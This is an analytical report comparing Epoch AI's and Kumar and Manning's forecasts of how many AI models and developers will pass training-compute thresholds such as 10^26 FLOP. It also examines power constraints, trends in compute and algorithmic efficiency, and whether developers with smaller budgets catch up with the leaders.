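The scenarios specify only the cost of the largest training run, so Epoch AI checked whether the world could power all the projected runs together. It added up the projected FLOP for all of a year's models, calculated how many of the best available chips, running all year, could do that much computation, and multiplied that number by the power each chip draws. In the median scenario, a year's models together need about five times as much compute as the largest one.

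An early version of the scenarios failed this check because the implied power demand for 2030 was too high in both the median and the aggressive scenario. Epoch AI responded by cutting the cost of the largest cluster from about $300 billion to $200 billion in the median scenario and from about $2 trillion to $1 trillion in the aggressive one. The published scenarios include this correction.

Even after the cuts, training in 2030 needs around 50 gigawatts in the median scenario, roughly the summer generating capacity of Pennsylvania, and about 700 gigawatts in the aggressive one. AI data centers worldwide had an estimated 11 gigawatts of capacity in 2024, and Epoch AI expects on the order of 100 by 2030. The aggressive scenario would also require up to $13 trillion of hardware, almost half of US GDP. Epoch AI calls this scenario plausible but unlikely, which seems generous because training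 alone would need about seven times the expected power supply.

Power would also be tight in the median scenario. Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, conclude in a white paper that more than 100 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide is plausible by 2030. They estimate that training, experiments and inference (running finished models) each use about a third of AI power now. If that split continued, training would get about 33 gigawatts out of 100, well short of the 50 that the median scenario needs. The 50-gigawatt figure assumes that every chip is state of the art and runs all year, so the real requirement would probably be higher. To meet it, total capacity would have to be well above 100 gigawatts, or developers would have to give training a larger share.

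### How well the method predicts the past

Epoch AI tested its approach by hiding recent data and predicting the number of new models in 2024. With data up to 2022, the predictions were off by five models on average across the top four compute thresholds. With data up to 2019, before GPT-3, they were off by 8.5.

Epoch AI takes this as some assurance that the projections to 2030 are roughly right. The five-year result is encouraging, since large language models barely existed in 2019. But an error of five models is large at the highest thresholds, where yearly counts are low. For instance, only four models passed 10^25 FLOP in 2023.

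The test also covers only part of the method. Epoch AI extrapolated the overall trend in training compute, whereas the real forecast builds that trend from investment, hardware prices and training time. The backtest therefore supports the general approach of extrapolating compute and drawing models from a historical distribution, but it isn't evidence about whether investment will reach $200 billion.

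### Why one count climbs and the other stays flat

Kumar and Manning forecast that the number of models released each year with training compute within a factor of ten of the largest run will stay almost constant, with a median of 14 to 16 from 2025 to 2028. Under the same assumptions, the number above 10^25 FLOP grows several-fold over those years.

Take the models within a factor of ten of the largest first. Their number is the compute they share divided by their average size:

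Number of models = (0.9 × total compute) ÷ average size

The average size can be written as a fraction of the largest model, and the largest model is itself a fraction of total compute. Total compute then cancels out:

Number of models = 0.9 ÷ (average size relative to the largest × largest model share)

The eleven such models in 2023 used about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in total, so their average size was about 22% of Gemini Ultra's. The formula gives eleven models if the largest model share is 37%, and 15 if it is 27.5%, the middle of the range that Kumar and Manning use.

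Growth in compute makes every model larger, but it doesn't put more models close to the leader. The flat count is close to an assumption, because the forecast draws the largest model's share of training compute from the same range every year. The count would change a lot if training became more or less concentrated. With the same average size, a share of 50% would give only eight models, and a share of 5% would give more than 80.

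The number of new models above a fixed threshold each year depends on how far the year's largest model is above it. Suppose the 90% pattern repeats further down, so that each tenfold band of sizes gets a tenth as much compute as the band above it. Its models are also about a tenth as large, so each band holds about the same number of models, around 15. Each year then adds about 15 models above the threshold for every factor of ten between the threshold and the year's largest model.

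The table below applies this shortcut, assuming that compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the largest model share is 27.5%, and the training share drops from 40% to 30% in 2027. The cumulative count for 10^25 FLOP includes the four models from 2023.

| Year | Largest model (FLOP) | New models above 10^25 | Cumulative above 10^25 | Cumulative above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 18 | 22 | 3 |
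| 2025 | 6.2 × 10^26 | 27 | 49 | 15 |
| 2026 | 2.6 × 10^27 | 36 | 85 | 36 |
| 2027 | 7.9 × 10^27 | 43 | 128 | 64 |
| 2028 | 3.2 × 10^28 | 53 | 181 | 102 |

The shortcut's estimates are somewhat above the full forecast's medians of 165 and 81 but well inside its 90% intervals. The shortcut also shows why Kumar and Manning describe the growth as faster than linear but slower than exponential. The largest model moves further above the threshold by a roughly constant factor each year, so each year adds about nine more models than the year before.

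The shortcut also suggests that the questionable 4.1-fold growth rate affects the model counts much less than it affects total compute. With threefold annual growth, total compute would end up almost five times smaller after five years, but the shortcut still gives 150 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 instead of 181, and 71 above 10^26 instead of 102. The counts change less because they depend on the logarithm of total compute. The count above 10^26 falls by a larger share because that threshold is closer to the frontier.

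In Epoch AI's forecast, growth above a fixed threshold has a similar cause, but the number of notable models limits it. The median count above 10^26 FLOP goes from about 10 at the start of 2026 to 30 a year later and 80 a year after that, nearly tripling each year. From 2028 to 2030 it grows only about 1.7-fold a year, because most of the notable models that could pass the threshold already do. The first models above 10^27 FLOP arrive about a year after the first above 10^26, but there are still more than 100 models above the higher threshold by 2030.

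Epoch AI's forecast takes the yearly number of models near the frontier as an input, so it can't confirm that this number stays flat. The median scenario assumes the number grows 11% a year, in line with a historical trend that Epoch AI calls weak. The conservative scenario keeps it at three a year, the historical median.

The ceiling in Epoch AI's forecast also comes partly from counting only notable models. In May 2025, at least 324 models were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 84 of them were both notable and had a compute estimate, so the method would have counted about a quarter of them. That threshold was three to four orders of magnitude below the largest training run, and in the median scenario 10^26 FLOP would be a little over three orders of magnitude below the largest run by 2030. If the same proportion held, the 235 notable models in the forecast would correspond to about 900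 models in all.

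## Where do the projections diverge, and how do they compare with what happened?

The two forecasts are close on how many models will be above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026 but far apart a year later. Kumar and Manning's median rises from 24 to 47, and Epoch AI's from about 30 to about 80. Public information isn't yet enough to tell which is closer, because only four known models have probably passed that threshold so far.

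### The same dates side by side

Kumar and Manning give totals for the end of each year, while Epoch AI gives them for the start. Epoch AI states this only for 2027 and 2030, but the other years belong to the same series. Its 80 models "by 2028" therefore come a year before Kumar and Manning's 81 in 2028, although the two figures look like a match. The table puts both on end-of-year dates.

| End of | Kumar and Manning, median | 90% interval | Epoch AI, median scenario |
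|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7 | 3 to 11 | about 10 |
| 2026 | 24 | 12 to 38 | about 30 |
| 2027 | 47 | 27 to 81 | about 80 |
| 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 | about 140 (interpolated) |
| 2029 | none | none | 235 |

Epoch AI's median projection for the end of 2027 is almost exactly at the top of Kumar and Manning's interval, so Kumar and Manning would give a count that high roughly a one-in-twenty chance.

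The forecasts agree more closely on the largest models. Both put the first models above 10^28 FLOP in 2028, and Kumar and Manning's median forecast is three such models by the end of that year.

### Why the gap opens in 2027

The size of the largest run explains only a little of the gap. For 2025 to 2028, Kumar and Manning draw the largest model share from a distribution that favours low values, with a median of about 16%. This gives a largest run of about 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 2027, compared with about 8 × 10^27 in the middle of that year in Epoch AI's median scenario. At Kumar and Manning's density of about 15 models per factor of ten, this difference accounts for about four of the 27 additional new models in Epoch AI's count for 2027.

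The number of models near the largest run should have the opposite effect. Kumar and Manning expect about 15 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run, while Epoch AI's median scenario has about eight in 2027.

The gap between the two forecasts must come from models well below the frontier. Epoch AI projects about 50 new models above 10^26 FLOP in 2027, and about 40 of them use less than a tenth of the largest run's compute. Kumar and Manning project only about eight models that far below the largest run. They put about the same number of models in each tenfold size band, whereas Epoch AI starts from a total of about 85 notable models in 2027 and puts most of them well below the frontier. By 2027 the 10^26 threshold is low enough to include many of these.

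Epoch AI's sensitivity analysis supports this, because its projections depend more on the total number of models and how compute is spread across them than on investment. Using a different historical year for that spread can by itself change the count by up to twofold, more than the 1.7-fold gap at the end of 2027.

Kumar and Manning reran their forecast with other assumptions. None of the changes alone lifts their median for the end of 2027 to 80.

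| Assumption | Models above 10^26, end of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 24 | 47 |
| Compute grows 3.7-fold a year, not 4.1-fold | 18 | 36 |
| Compute grows 4.85-fold a year | 31 | 59 |
| Training gets 70% to 90% of compute | 34 | 63 |
| Smaller models get a much larger share of training compute | 21 | 55 |
| Largest model share equally likely to be anywhere from 5% to 50% | 21 | 40 |
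| Epoch AI's median scenario | 30 | 80 |

Kumar and Manning print identical results for the test in the training-share row and for a milder version of the test on smaller models, so one of the two tables is wrong. The numbers fit the training-share test, because they raise the 2024 count of models above 10^25 FLOP from 23 to 46, about what doubling training's share would do. But Epoch AI had found only 24 such models, so this variation gives nearly twice the observed count for 2024, the only year that can be checked.

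### Did computing capacity grow as assumed?

Kumar and Manning's 4.1-fold growth rate is a weighted average of the 3.4-fold growth in Dean's forecast for the leading company and the 6.3-fold growth in total training compute from 2017 to 2023. They give Dean's figure three times as much weight and call the choice subjective.

World capacity has grown more slowly than that, at 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total stock will eventually grow about 2.5-fold a year too.

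The leading developers' compute has grown faster than the world's. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a threefold rise in spending would normally buy about four times the compute. The same rise may have bought less in 2026, when the price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30%.

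A 4.1-fold rate therefore looks about right for the leaders and too high for the world. The leaders matter more here because most training compute goes into models near the frontier, but they can't outgrow the world forever. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes a case in which two companies with 20% of the world's compute quadruple it every year while the world total triples. They would hold about 80% within five years. That leaves room for fast growth until 2028, but not much longer.

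Epoch AI's assumption about hardware for the largest training run has held up well. Its median scenario assumes that the largest cluster's computing power grows about threefold a year, from about 83,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2025 to about 740,000 at the start of 2027. By Epoch AI's count, the computing power of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a rate of 3.3-fold a year. The largest known site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

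The largest training runs have not kept up with the hardware. Epoch AI's median scenario implies a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by autumn 2026. The largest run on record, GPT-6 Astra, used roughly 9 × 10^26 FLOP, less than a third of that.

### Where the compute went instead

Most of the extra capacity has gone to experiments and to running finished models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which about $500 million (10%) went to final training runs. R&D was only part of OpenAI's compute, so final runs took less than 10% of the total, compared with the 40% that Kumar and Manning assume.

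This affects Kumar and Manning's forecast less than it seems to. They take the starting level of training compute from existing models, so the error would cancel out if the true share were 8% every year. A change in the share would matter, though, and they expect it to fall from 40% to 30% in 2027. OpenAI's compute was already moving towards inference in 2025, when R&D and inference each used about half, after R&D had used the larger part in 2024. If the share going to final runs also fell, the decline they expect in 2027 started early.

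Runs were also smaller because a change in training methods let GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 with less compute. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute. That is under about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, so they are above the EU's threshold but below 10^26. Both forecasts extrapolate from years when the best models were usually among the largest.

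Whether this lasts depends on reinforcement learning, the main technique behind reasoning models, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the successful attempts. Epoch AI expected training compute to start rising again, partly because it estimated that developers could increase the compute used for reinforcement learning tenfold every four months.

Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, is more doubtful that developers will find this worthwhile. Using OpenAI's benchmark results, he calculates that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Developers could make large increases while the starting amount was tiny, but he expects such increases to become impractical soon. Most further gains would then come from letting models reason for longer, which adds nothing to training compute.

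GPT-6 Astra is some evidence for Epoch AI's view, since its estimated compute is about 14 times GPT-4.5's. But it is one model from one company, and Ord's argument would still apply to the next tenfold increase.

### Fewer notable models

In Epoch AI's median scenario, the yearly number of notable models with known compute grows 18% a year, from 44 in 2023 to 61 in 2025. Epoch AI's trend for all notable models, including those with unknown compute, was 12% growth a year, from 70 to 88.

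The count has fallen instead. Stanford HAI, using Epoch AI's database, reports 119 notable models in 2023, 98 in 2024 and 95 in 2025. Its totals are higher than Epoch AI's, probably because they include models built on the same base model and because Epoch AI keeps adding older models to the database. If the number of separately trained models fell in proportion, it dropped from 70 in 2023 to about 56 in 2025 instead of rising to 88.

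Some of the fall must be due to recording delay, since the AI Index uses a copy of the database from February 2026. But for growth of 12% a year to have continued, late additions would have to raise the 2025 total by more than half, to about 150, which is a lot to expect.

If the number of models per year stayed at 61 instead of growing 18% a year, and the same fraction of each year's models passed 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's count for the end of 2027 would be about 63 instead of 80. That would remove about half of the gap between the two forecasts.

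### The forecasts and the record

At 10^25 FLOP, Kumar and Manning's projection closely matches Epoch AI's count. Their medians of 23 models at the end of 2024 and 45 at the end of 2025 imply about 34 in mid-2025, when Epoch AI's list had 33. The agreement is partly luck, because many of the list's entries are uncertain.

The four models known to have used at least 10^26 FLOP in training are Grok-3, Claude Opus 4, Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra. Forecasts for the end of 2026 are 24 and about 30 such models. The true count is certainly higher than four, because developers rarely disclose compute any more, and Epoch AI says it has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025.

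One way to test the higher numbers is to ask whether the developers had enough chips. Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025 give OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI about 6.1 million H100-equivalents between them. Suppose half of that went to R&D and a tenth of the R&D half to final training runs, as the OpenAI figures suggest:

6.1 million × 5% ≈ 306,000 chips

306,000 chips × 8,760 hours × 1.07 × 10^18 FLOP per hour ≈ 2.9 × 10^27 FLOP a year

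If their capacity kept growing three- or fourfold a year, it would average about twice the December 2025 level over 2026, enough for about 5.7 × 10^27 FLOP. That would cover 19 runs averaging 3 × 10^26 FLOP each. Kumar and Manning's medians imply 17 new models above 10^26 FLOP in 2026, and Epoch AI's imply about 20.

The forecasts are therefore physically possible, but that conclusion depends heavily on the assumed average run size. Three runs as large as GPT-6 Astra would use nearly half of the total. The 10% share is also based on one company in one year.

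If each of the five developers had released three models above 10^26 FLOP since the start of 2025, the total would be 15, which is below both medians but inside Kumar and Manning's 90% interval. A total near 15 seems more likely than 30, because so many of the leading models of 2025 used less than 10^26 FLOP.

### From models to developers

Both methods produce a list of models by size without assigning them to companies, so the number of developers has to be worked out separately.

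Kumar and Manning's forecast accounts for the number of developers indirectly, through the largest model's share of a year's training compute, which they treat as a measure of how concentrated the field is. A 50% share leaves room for at most two developers at that scale, and a 5% share leaves room for twenty. They expect more developers to join, citing xAI, Inflection and Mistral as newcomers, so they favour low shares for 2025 to 2028. Without that adjustment, their median forecast for the number of models above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2028 would be 68 instead of 81. The extra 13 models come from assuming that the number of developers will grow, so the forecast can't serve as evidence of that growth.

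Turning models into developers takes one more number:

Developers = models ÷ average models per developer

The average number of models above 10^25 FLOP per developer has been rising. At the end of 2023, three developers had trained four such models, or 1.3 each. A year later, at least ten developers had trained 24, or at most 2.4 each, and by mid-2025 twelve developers had trained 33, or 2.75 each. Among those twelve, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic averaged 6.3 models, and the other nine averaged 1.6.

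| Forecast | Models | Developers at 2.75 models each | Developers at 6.3 models each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning, above 10^25, end of 2028 | 165 | 60 | 26 |
| Kumar and Manning, above 10^26, end of 2028 | 81 | 29 | 13 |
| Epoch AI, above 10^26, end of 2029 | 235 | 85 | 37 |

The same forecast can thus mean 26 developers or 60. The higher figures are probably overestimates, because established developers keep adding models and the average number of models per developer keeps rising.

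The forecast for 10^25 FLOP could come true even without new developers. Growing from 33 models in mid-2025 to 165 at the end of 2028 would take 132 more, or about three per year from each of twelve developers. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI released 19 notable models in 2025, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. Many of these were small or shared a base with another model, so the counts overstate how many large models each company trained, but three large models a year is not an unusual pace for a company with the hardware.

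## How does cheaper training increase the number of capable developers?

A developer that can't afford to match the leaders today can wait, because training a model to a given level of performance gets cheaper every year. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of almost fourfold a year. The cost of matching GPT-3 has also dropped quickly.

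*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses the ImageNet figures to introduce a simple model of how capabilities spread from a few rich developers to many poorer ones. Most later arguments about the number of capable developers build on this model or dispute one of its assumptions.

### From money to capability

The model splits the link between money and capability into two steps. Hardware prices determine how many FLOP a developer gets for its money, and algorithmic efficiency determines how good a model it gets for those FLOP:

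performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

f_h converts dollars into FLOP, and f_a converts FLOP into performance on a measure such as loss. Pilz and colleagues call the combination compute efficiency. Both functions improve over time, so the same investment buys better performance each year.

Cheaper training has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, so developers that could already afford that level move past it.

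Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large company, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a constant budget. At first, none can train a model with some "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large company gets there first, then the mid-sized company, and finally the individual. By then the large company is far beyond it. The largest spenders therefore reach new capabilities, including dangerous ones, before everyone else.

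With constant budgets, the delay depends only on the ratio between the budgets and the yearly gain in efficiency:

delay in years = ln(budget ratio) ÷ ln(yearly gain)

If efficiency improves 3.9-fold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget stays 1.7 years behind, and one with a hundredth stays 3.4 years behind.

### What the model assumes

The example assumes that every developer gets the same efficiency gains at the same time. This matters a lot for the count, because a developer that misses a year's gains still faces last year's cost. Pilz and colleagues doubt that the assumption holds in practice. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost nothing comparable for GPT-4 in 2023. When developers don't publish new methods, the methods spread mainly through leaks, staff who change employers, and independent discovery. *On the Origin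 of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that gains may also be smaller for small training runs.

Access to hardware is unequal too. Google and Amazon design their own chips and pay only their manufacturing partners for them. According to Epoch AI's figures for late 2025, Google's TPU v6e chip gave it about 2.5 times as much peak performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 gave buyers. Few other developers could buy chips on those terms.

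The example also holds budgets constant, although the leaders' budgets are growing fast. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* put the growth in frontier training costs at 3.5-fold a year in November 2026. If efficiency improves 3.9-fold a year for everyone, the leader's effective compute grows 3.9 × 3.5 = 13.7-fold a year, while a developer on a fixed budget gets only the 3.9-fold growth from efficiency. The fixed-budget developer then needs almost two years to match one year of the leader's growth, so its delay behind the leader gets longer every year.

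Finally, developers in the example use only models they trained themselves. In reality, people can pay to use a leader's model, download an open-weight one, or steal a model's parameters. Each of these spreads capabilities without adding to the number of developers.

### How fast the cost falls

The access effect becomes a projection once the yearly gains have numbers:

cost after t years = starting cost ÷ (hardware gain × algorithmic gain)^t

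The number of capable developers is then the number whose budget is at least as large as that cost.

At $2 per GPU-hour, $40 million now pays for a training run of about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That is as much as GPT-4 used, though today's methods would produce a much better model than GPT-4. Most forecasts assume that hardware improves 1.3-fold a year over the long run.

The usual range for algorithmic gains comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They used evaluations of more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 to fit a scaling law in which a developer needs less data and fewer parameters each year to reach the same loss. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. That is a gain of about 2.8-fold a year, usually rounded to three, with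 an interval of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

| Years from now | Algorithmic gain of 1.8x a year | 3x a year | 5.3x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| 1 | $17 million | $10 million | $5.8 million |
| 2 | $7.3 million | $2.6 million | $840,000 |
| 3 | $3.1 million | $670,000 | $120,000 |
| 4 | $1.3 million | $170,000 | $18,000 |
| **Time until $1 million is enough** | **4.3 years** | **2.7 years** | **1.9 years** |

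Counting from December 2026, a $1 million budget becomes enough in late 2028 at the fastest rate and in spring 2031 at the slowest. Uncertainty in this one rate therefore shifts the date by almost two and a half years. The smallest figures in the table should not be taken literally. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues warn that their data include no efficiency gains as large as a long extrapolation implies, and that they have no compelling evidence that very small models can match much larger ones.

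The cost of the same number of FLOP takes far longer to fall to $1 million than the cost of the same capability, because only hardware improvements reduce it. At a 1.3-fold improvement a year, it takes 14 years. The number of developers with a given capability can therefore grow much faster than the number above a fixed compute threshold.

How much a falling cost increases the number of capable developers depends on how many organizations have each size of budget. Developers rarely publish their training budgets, so any figure is a guess. If ten times as many organizations could spend $1 million on a training run as could spend $10 million, and the same pattern held at other sizes, the number of capable developers would grow as fast as the cost falls, or 3.9-fold a year in the middle column. If only three times as many could, it would grow 1.9-fold a year. Both estimates hold each organization's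 budget constant and include every organization that could train such a model, whether or not it wants to.

### The latest estimates of both rates

Hardware performance per dollar has been improving faster than 1.3-fold a year. Epoch AI divided the total performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by the money spent on them, and found that it grew 49% a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

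These figures use purchase prices and peak speeds, so they are a poor guide to what a small developer pays to rent chips. After rental prices rose 30% in 2026, a developer renting the same chips as the year before got only about 0.77 times as much computing per dollar. With a threefold algorithmic gain, its cost of reaching a given capability would still have fallen, but by 2.3-fold instead of 4.5-fold.

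Estimates of algorithmic gains have risen more, and they disagree more. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale and placed 179 models on it. To separate better methods from more compute, they measured how much capability rises with compute within three generations of Meta's Llama models, since models of one generation share a training recipe. They attributed any improvement that compute could not explain to better algorithms and data. This gave a central estimate of sixfold a year, but the Llama 2 models alone gave fourfold and the Llama 3.1 models twentyfold. The full range ran from no gain to fiftyfold.

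MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls, which is closer to what a follower needs to know. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI.) For each of several capability levels, it fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median line falls 16-fold a year, and a weighted average that relies on the author's judgement falls 60-fold. For the following year, the author expects a fall of about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

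Fits like these often rest on a handful of models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, mentions one that gives an implausible 30,000-fold a year. Epoch AI's own best guess, which includes post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. It suspects that better training data explains much of the gain. That would be consistent with Gundlach's low estimate in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, which is about 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stay fixed.

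The table below repeats the $40 million example with the newer hardware rate of 1.49-fold a year.

| Estimate | Algorithmic gain per year | Time until $1 million is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 1.6x | 4.2 years |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3x | 2.5 years |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6x | 1.7 years |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10x | 1.4 years |
| MIRI's expectation | 20x | 1.1 years |

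The newer hardware rate brings the date forward by only about three months when algorithms improve threefold a year, while the choice of algorithmic rate can move it by three years. A rate of about 1.6-fold is probably too low here, because a follower can use better data as well as better algorithms. The rates above tenfold include gains that may not last, such as the one-time jump from reasoning models, and some of the improvement may come from training towards the benchmarks. A rate between threefold and tenfold seems the safest assumption, which puts the wait at roughly one and a half to two and a half years.

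### Do modest budgets catch up with the leaders?

Nearly everyone accepts the access effect, but people disagree about whether the leaders will stay ahead despite it. Pilz and colleagues expect them to, as long as extra performance remains valuable. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that diminishing returns will shrink the lead until it hardly matters.

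Their argument compares two developers at the start of a race. Each spends $1,000 on its first model, which buys about 10^20 FLOP. The follower spends $1,000 every year after that, while the leader spends 3.57 times more each year. Both benefit equally from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. Their models' loss follows a published scaling law:

loss = 1070 × FLOP^(−0.155) + 1.7

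The 1.7 is a floor that no amount of compute can get below. Algorithmic gains count as extra FLOP. These are the results of the formula:

| Years | Leader's compute relative to follower's | Follower's loss above the floor | Leader's loss above the floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 times | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 45 times | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 580 times | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
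| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The gap peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though the leader's spending advantage keeps growing. It shrinks because each doubling of compute removes about 10% of the loss above the floor, which is a tiny improvement once little of that loss is left. An older version of the scaling law, with a flatter slope, delays the peak to about ten years.

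By ratio, however, the follower is falling further behind. Its loss above the floor is 1.8 times the leader's after three years and seven times after ten, and this ratio never stops growing. Whether the follower is catching up depends on whether the difference or the ratio matters.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a group that includes all three authors, generalizes this point. It proves that when two developers' compute grows at different exponential rates, their results eventually converge on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score out of 100%. Most measures without a limit don't converge, because the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow.

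The length of task that a model can complete is one measure without an obvious limit. Suppose a task consists of many independent steps, and a model fails at each with a small probability ε. The longest task it completes with a 50% success rate has about 0.69 ÷ ε steps. Fogelson and colleagues derive, under simplifying assumptions, that the error per step is proportional to the loss above the floor. If so, the leader in the table can complete tasks seven times as long as the follower can after ten years. Both would score close to 100% on a test of short tasks.

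Chess engines can probably keep getting stronger for a long time with more compute, so a rich developer could stay ahead on playing strength. But any cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion, so the leader's advantage doesn't matter to someone who only wants to beat humans.

Pilz and colleagues allow for both cases. They expect the leaders' advantage to shrink where performance reaches a ceiling, as it did in handwritten digit recognition, or where returns diminish quickly. In direct competition, such as trading and law, they expect even a small lead to stay valuable. So the disagreement is mostly about which capabilities have ceilings, and much less about the mathematics.

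### What the data show so far

The data in *Meek Models* are inconclusive, as Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge. The best model available at a fixed price per token moved closer to the best model overall on the MMLU-Pro benchmark. But when the paper grouped models by number of parameters, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or even grow.

The capability scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues is a more useful test because it has no upper limit. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year. Better algorithms alone would give a developer with constant compute about 0.30 units a year. Hardware that improves 1.49-fold a year would raise this to about 0.36 units for a developer with a constant budget. Each year, that developer would fall behind by almost 0.2 units, or about four months of frontier progress. These figures are rough, since estimates of the gain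 from algorithms alone run from 0.1 to 0.5 units, but they support Pilz and colleagues on this kind of measure.

Real followers have done better than this, partly because their budgets are growing. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the same method. On the scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, a tenfold difference in compute should equal about eight months of frontier progress, twice the four-month lag. But eight points is about seven months of progress at the index's trend rate of 14 points a year, so the lag may be close to what a tenfold compute gap would produce.

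In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came third on Artificial Analysis's index. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* says that Moonshot competes with Anthropic and OpenAI with far fewer resources. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), the release came ten weeks after Anthropic's chief executive estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. The release and the estimate are not quite comparable, because Kimi K3 showed strength on general benchmarks and not specifically in cyber.

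Efficiency gains that everyone shares can't explain results like this, because they don't close the gap between developers. As Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out, if two developers benefit equally from the same trick, a tenfold compute gap stays tenfold. A follower can close it only with gains that the leader doesn't get. Epoch AI thinks distillation is the most plausible source of these gains, and that it cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Interconnects, however, thinks distillation from American models contributed little to Kimi K3. If that is right, Moonshot either found unusually good methods of its own or had more compute than outsiders assume.

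### Does cheaper training make the leaders spend less?

If the leaders responded to cheaper training by spending less, followers could catch up even on measures with no upper limit. Many commentators predicted something like this in early 2025, when DeepSeek showed that its V3 model could match Meta's Llama 3 405B with about a tenth of the compute used for comparable models. A few weeks later, Epoch AI argued that the leaders would spend more.

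A method that makes every FLOP more productive also makes the largest runs more rewarding (the performance effect). DeepSeek's innovations in V3 should work at the largest scales, so Epoch AI expected them to encourage larger runs. Distillation, by contrast, mostly helps other developers reach a level that someone has already reached, so it increases the number of capable developers without giving the leaders much reason to scale up.

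Epoch AI also expected cheaper AI to attract more customers. In its view, spending on AI will depend on how easily AI can replace other things people pay for, above all labour. If AI replaces them easily, lower prices will draw more money into it; otherwise, people will buy what they need and keep the savings. People who expect cheaper AI to increase demand often cite the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient use of a resource increases total consumption of it. Epoch AI considers this a poor guide, since most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency reduces consumption.

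US spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000 while prices collapsed, then fell as a share of GDP as the market became saturated. Epoch AI thinks AI spending could avoid this decline because AI may eventually do much of the work people do now. In early 2025, spending on all computing hardware was about 0.6% of US GDP, while labour received about 60%.

Events since then fit the rebound argument fairly well. GPT-5 looked like a saving, but OpenAI then trained GPT-6 Astra with far more compute than any of its earlier models. That increase doesn't prove that efficiency caused the extra spending, because investors may have put money into AI for other reasons, but it makes a large cut in the leaders' spending look unlikely for now.

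A rebound makes the largest training run larger, so fewer developers stay within a factor of ten of it. It reduces the number that can reach a fixed capability only if it pushes up the price of chips, which may already have happened in 2026.

### What evidence would separate the views

The most direct test would compare the best model trained each year for, say, $1 million with the best model overall. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the gap in benchmark scores should grow, peak and then shrink. If the leaders' advantage lasts as Pilz and colleagues expect, the gap in task length or capability points should stay wide or grow. Both can happen at once, so the test needs both kinds of measure. It also needs the training costs of small models, which developers seldom publish, and must separate out distilled models, whose stated cost leaves out the expensive model they learned from.

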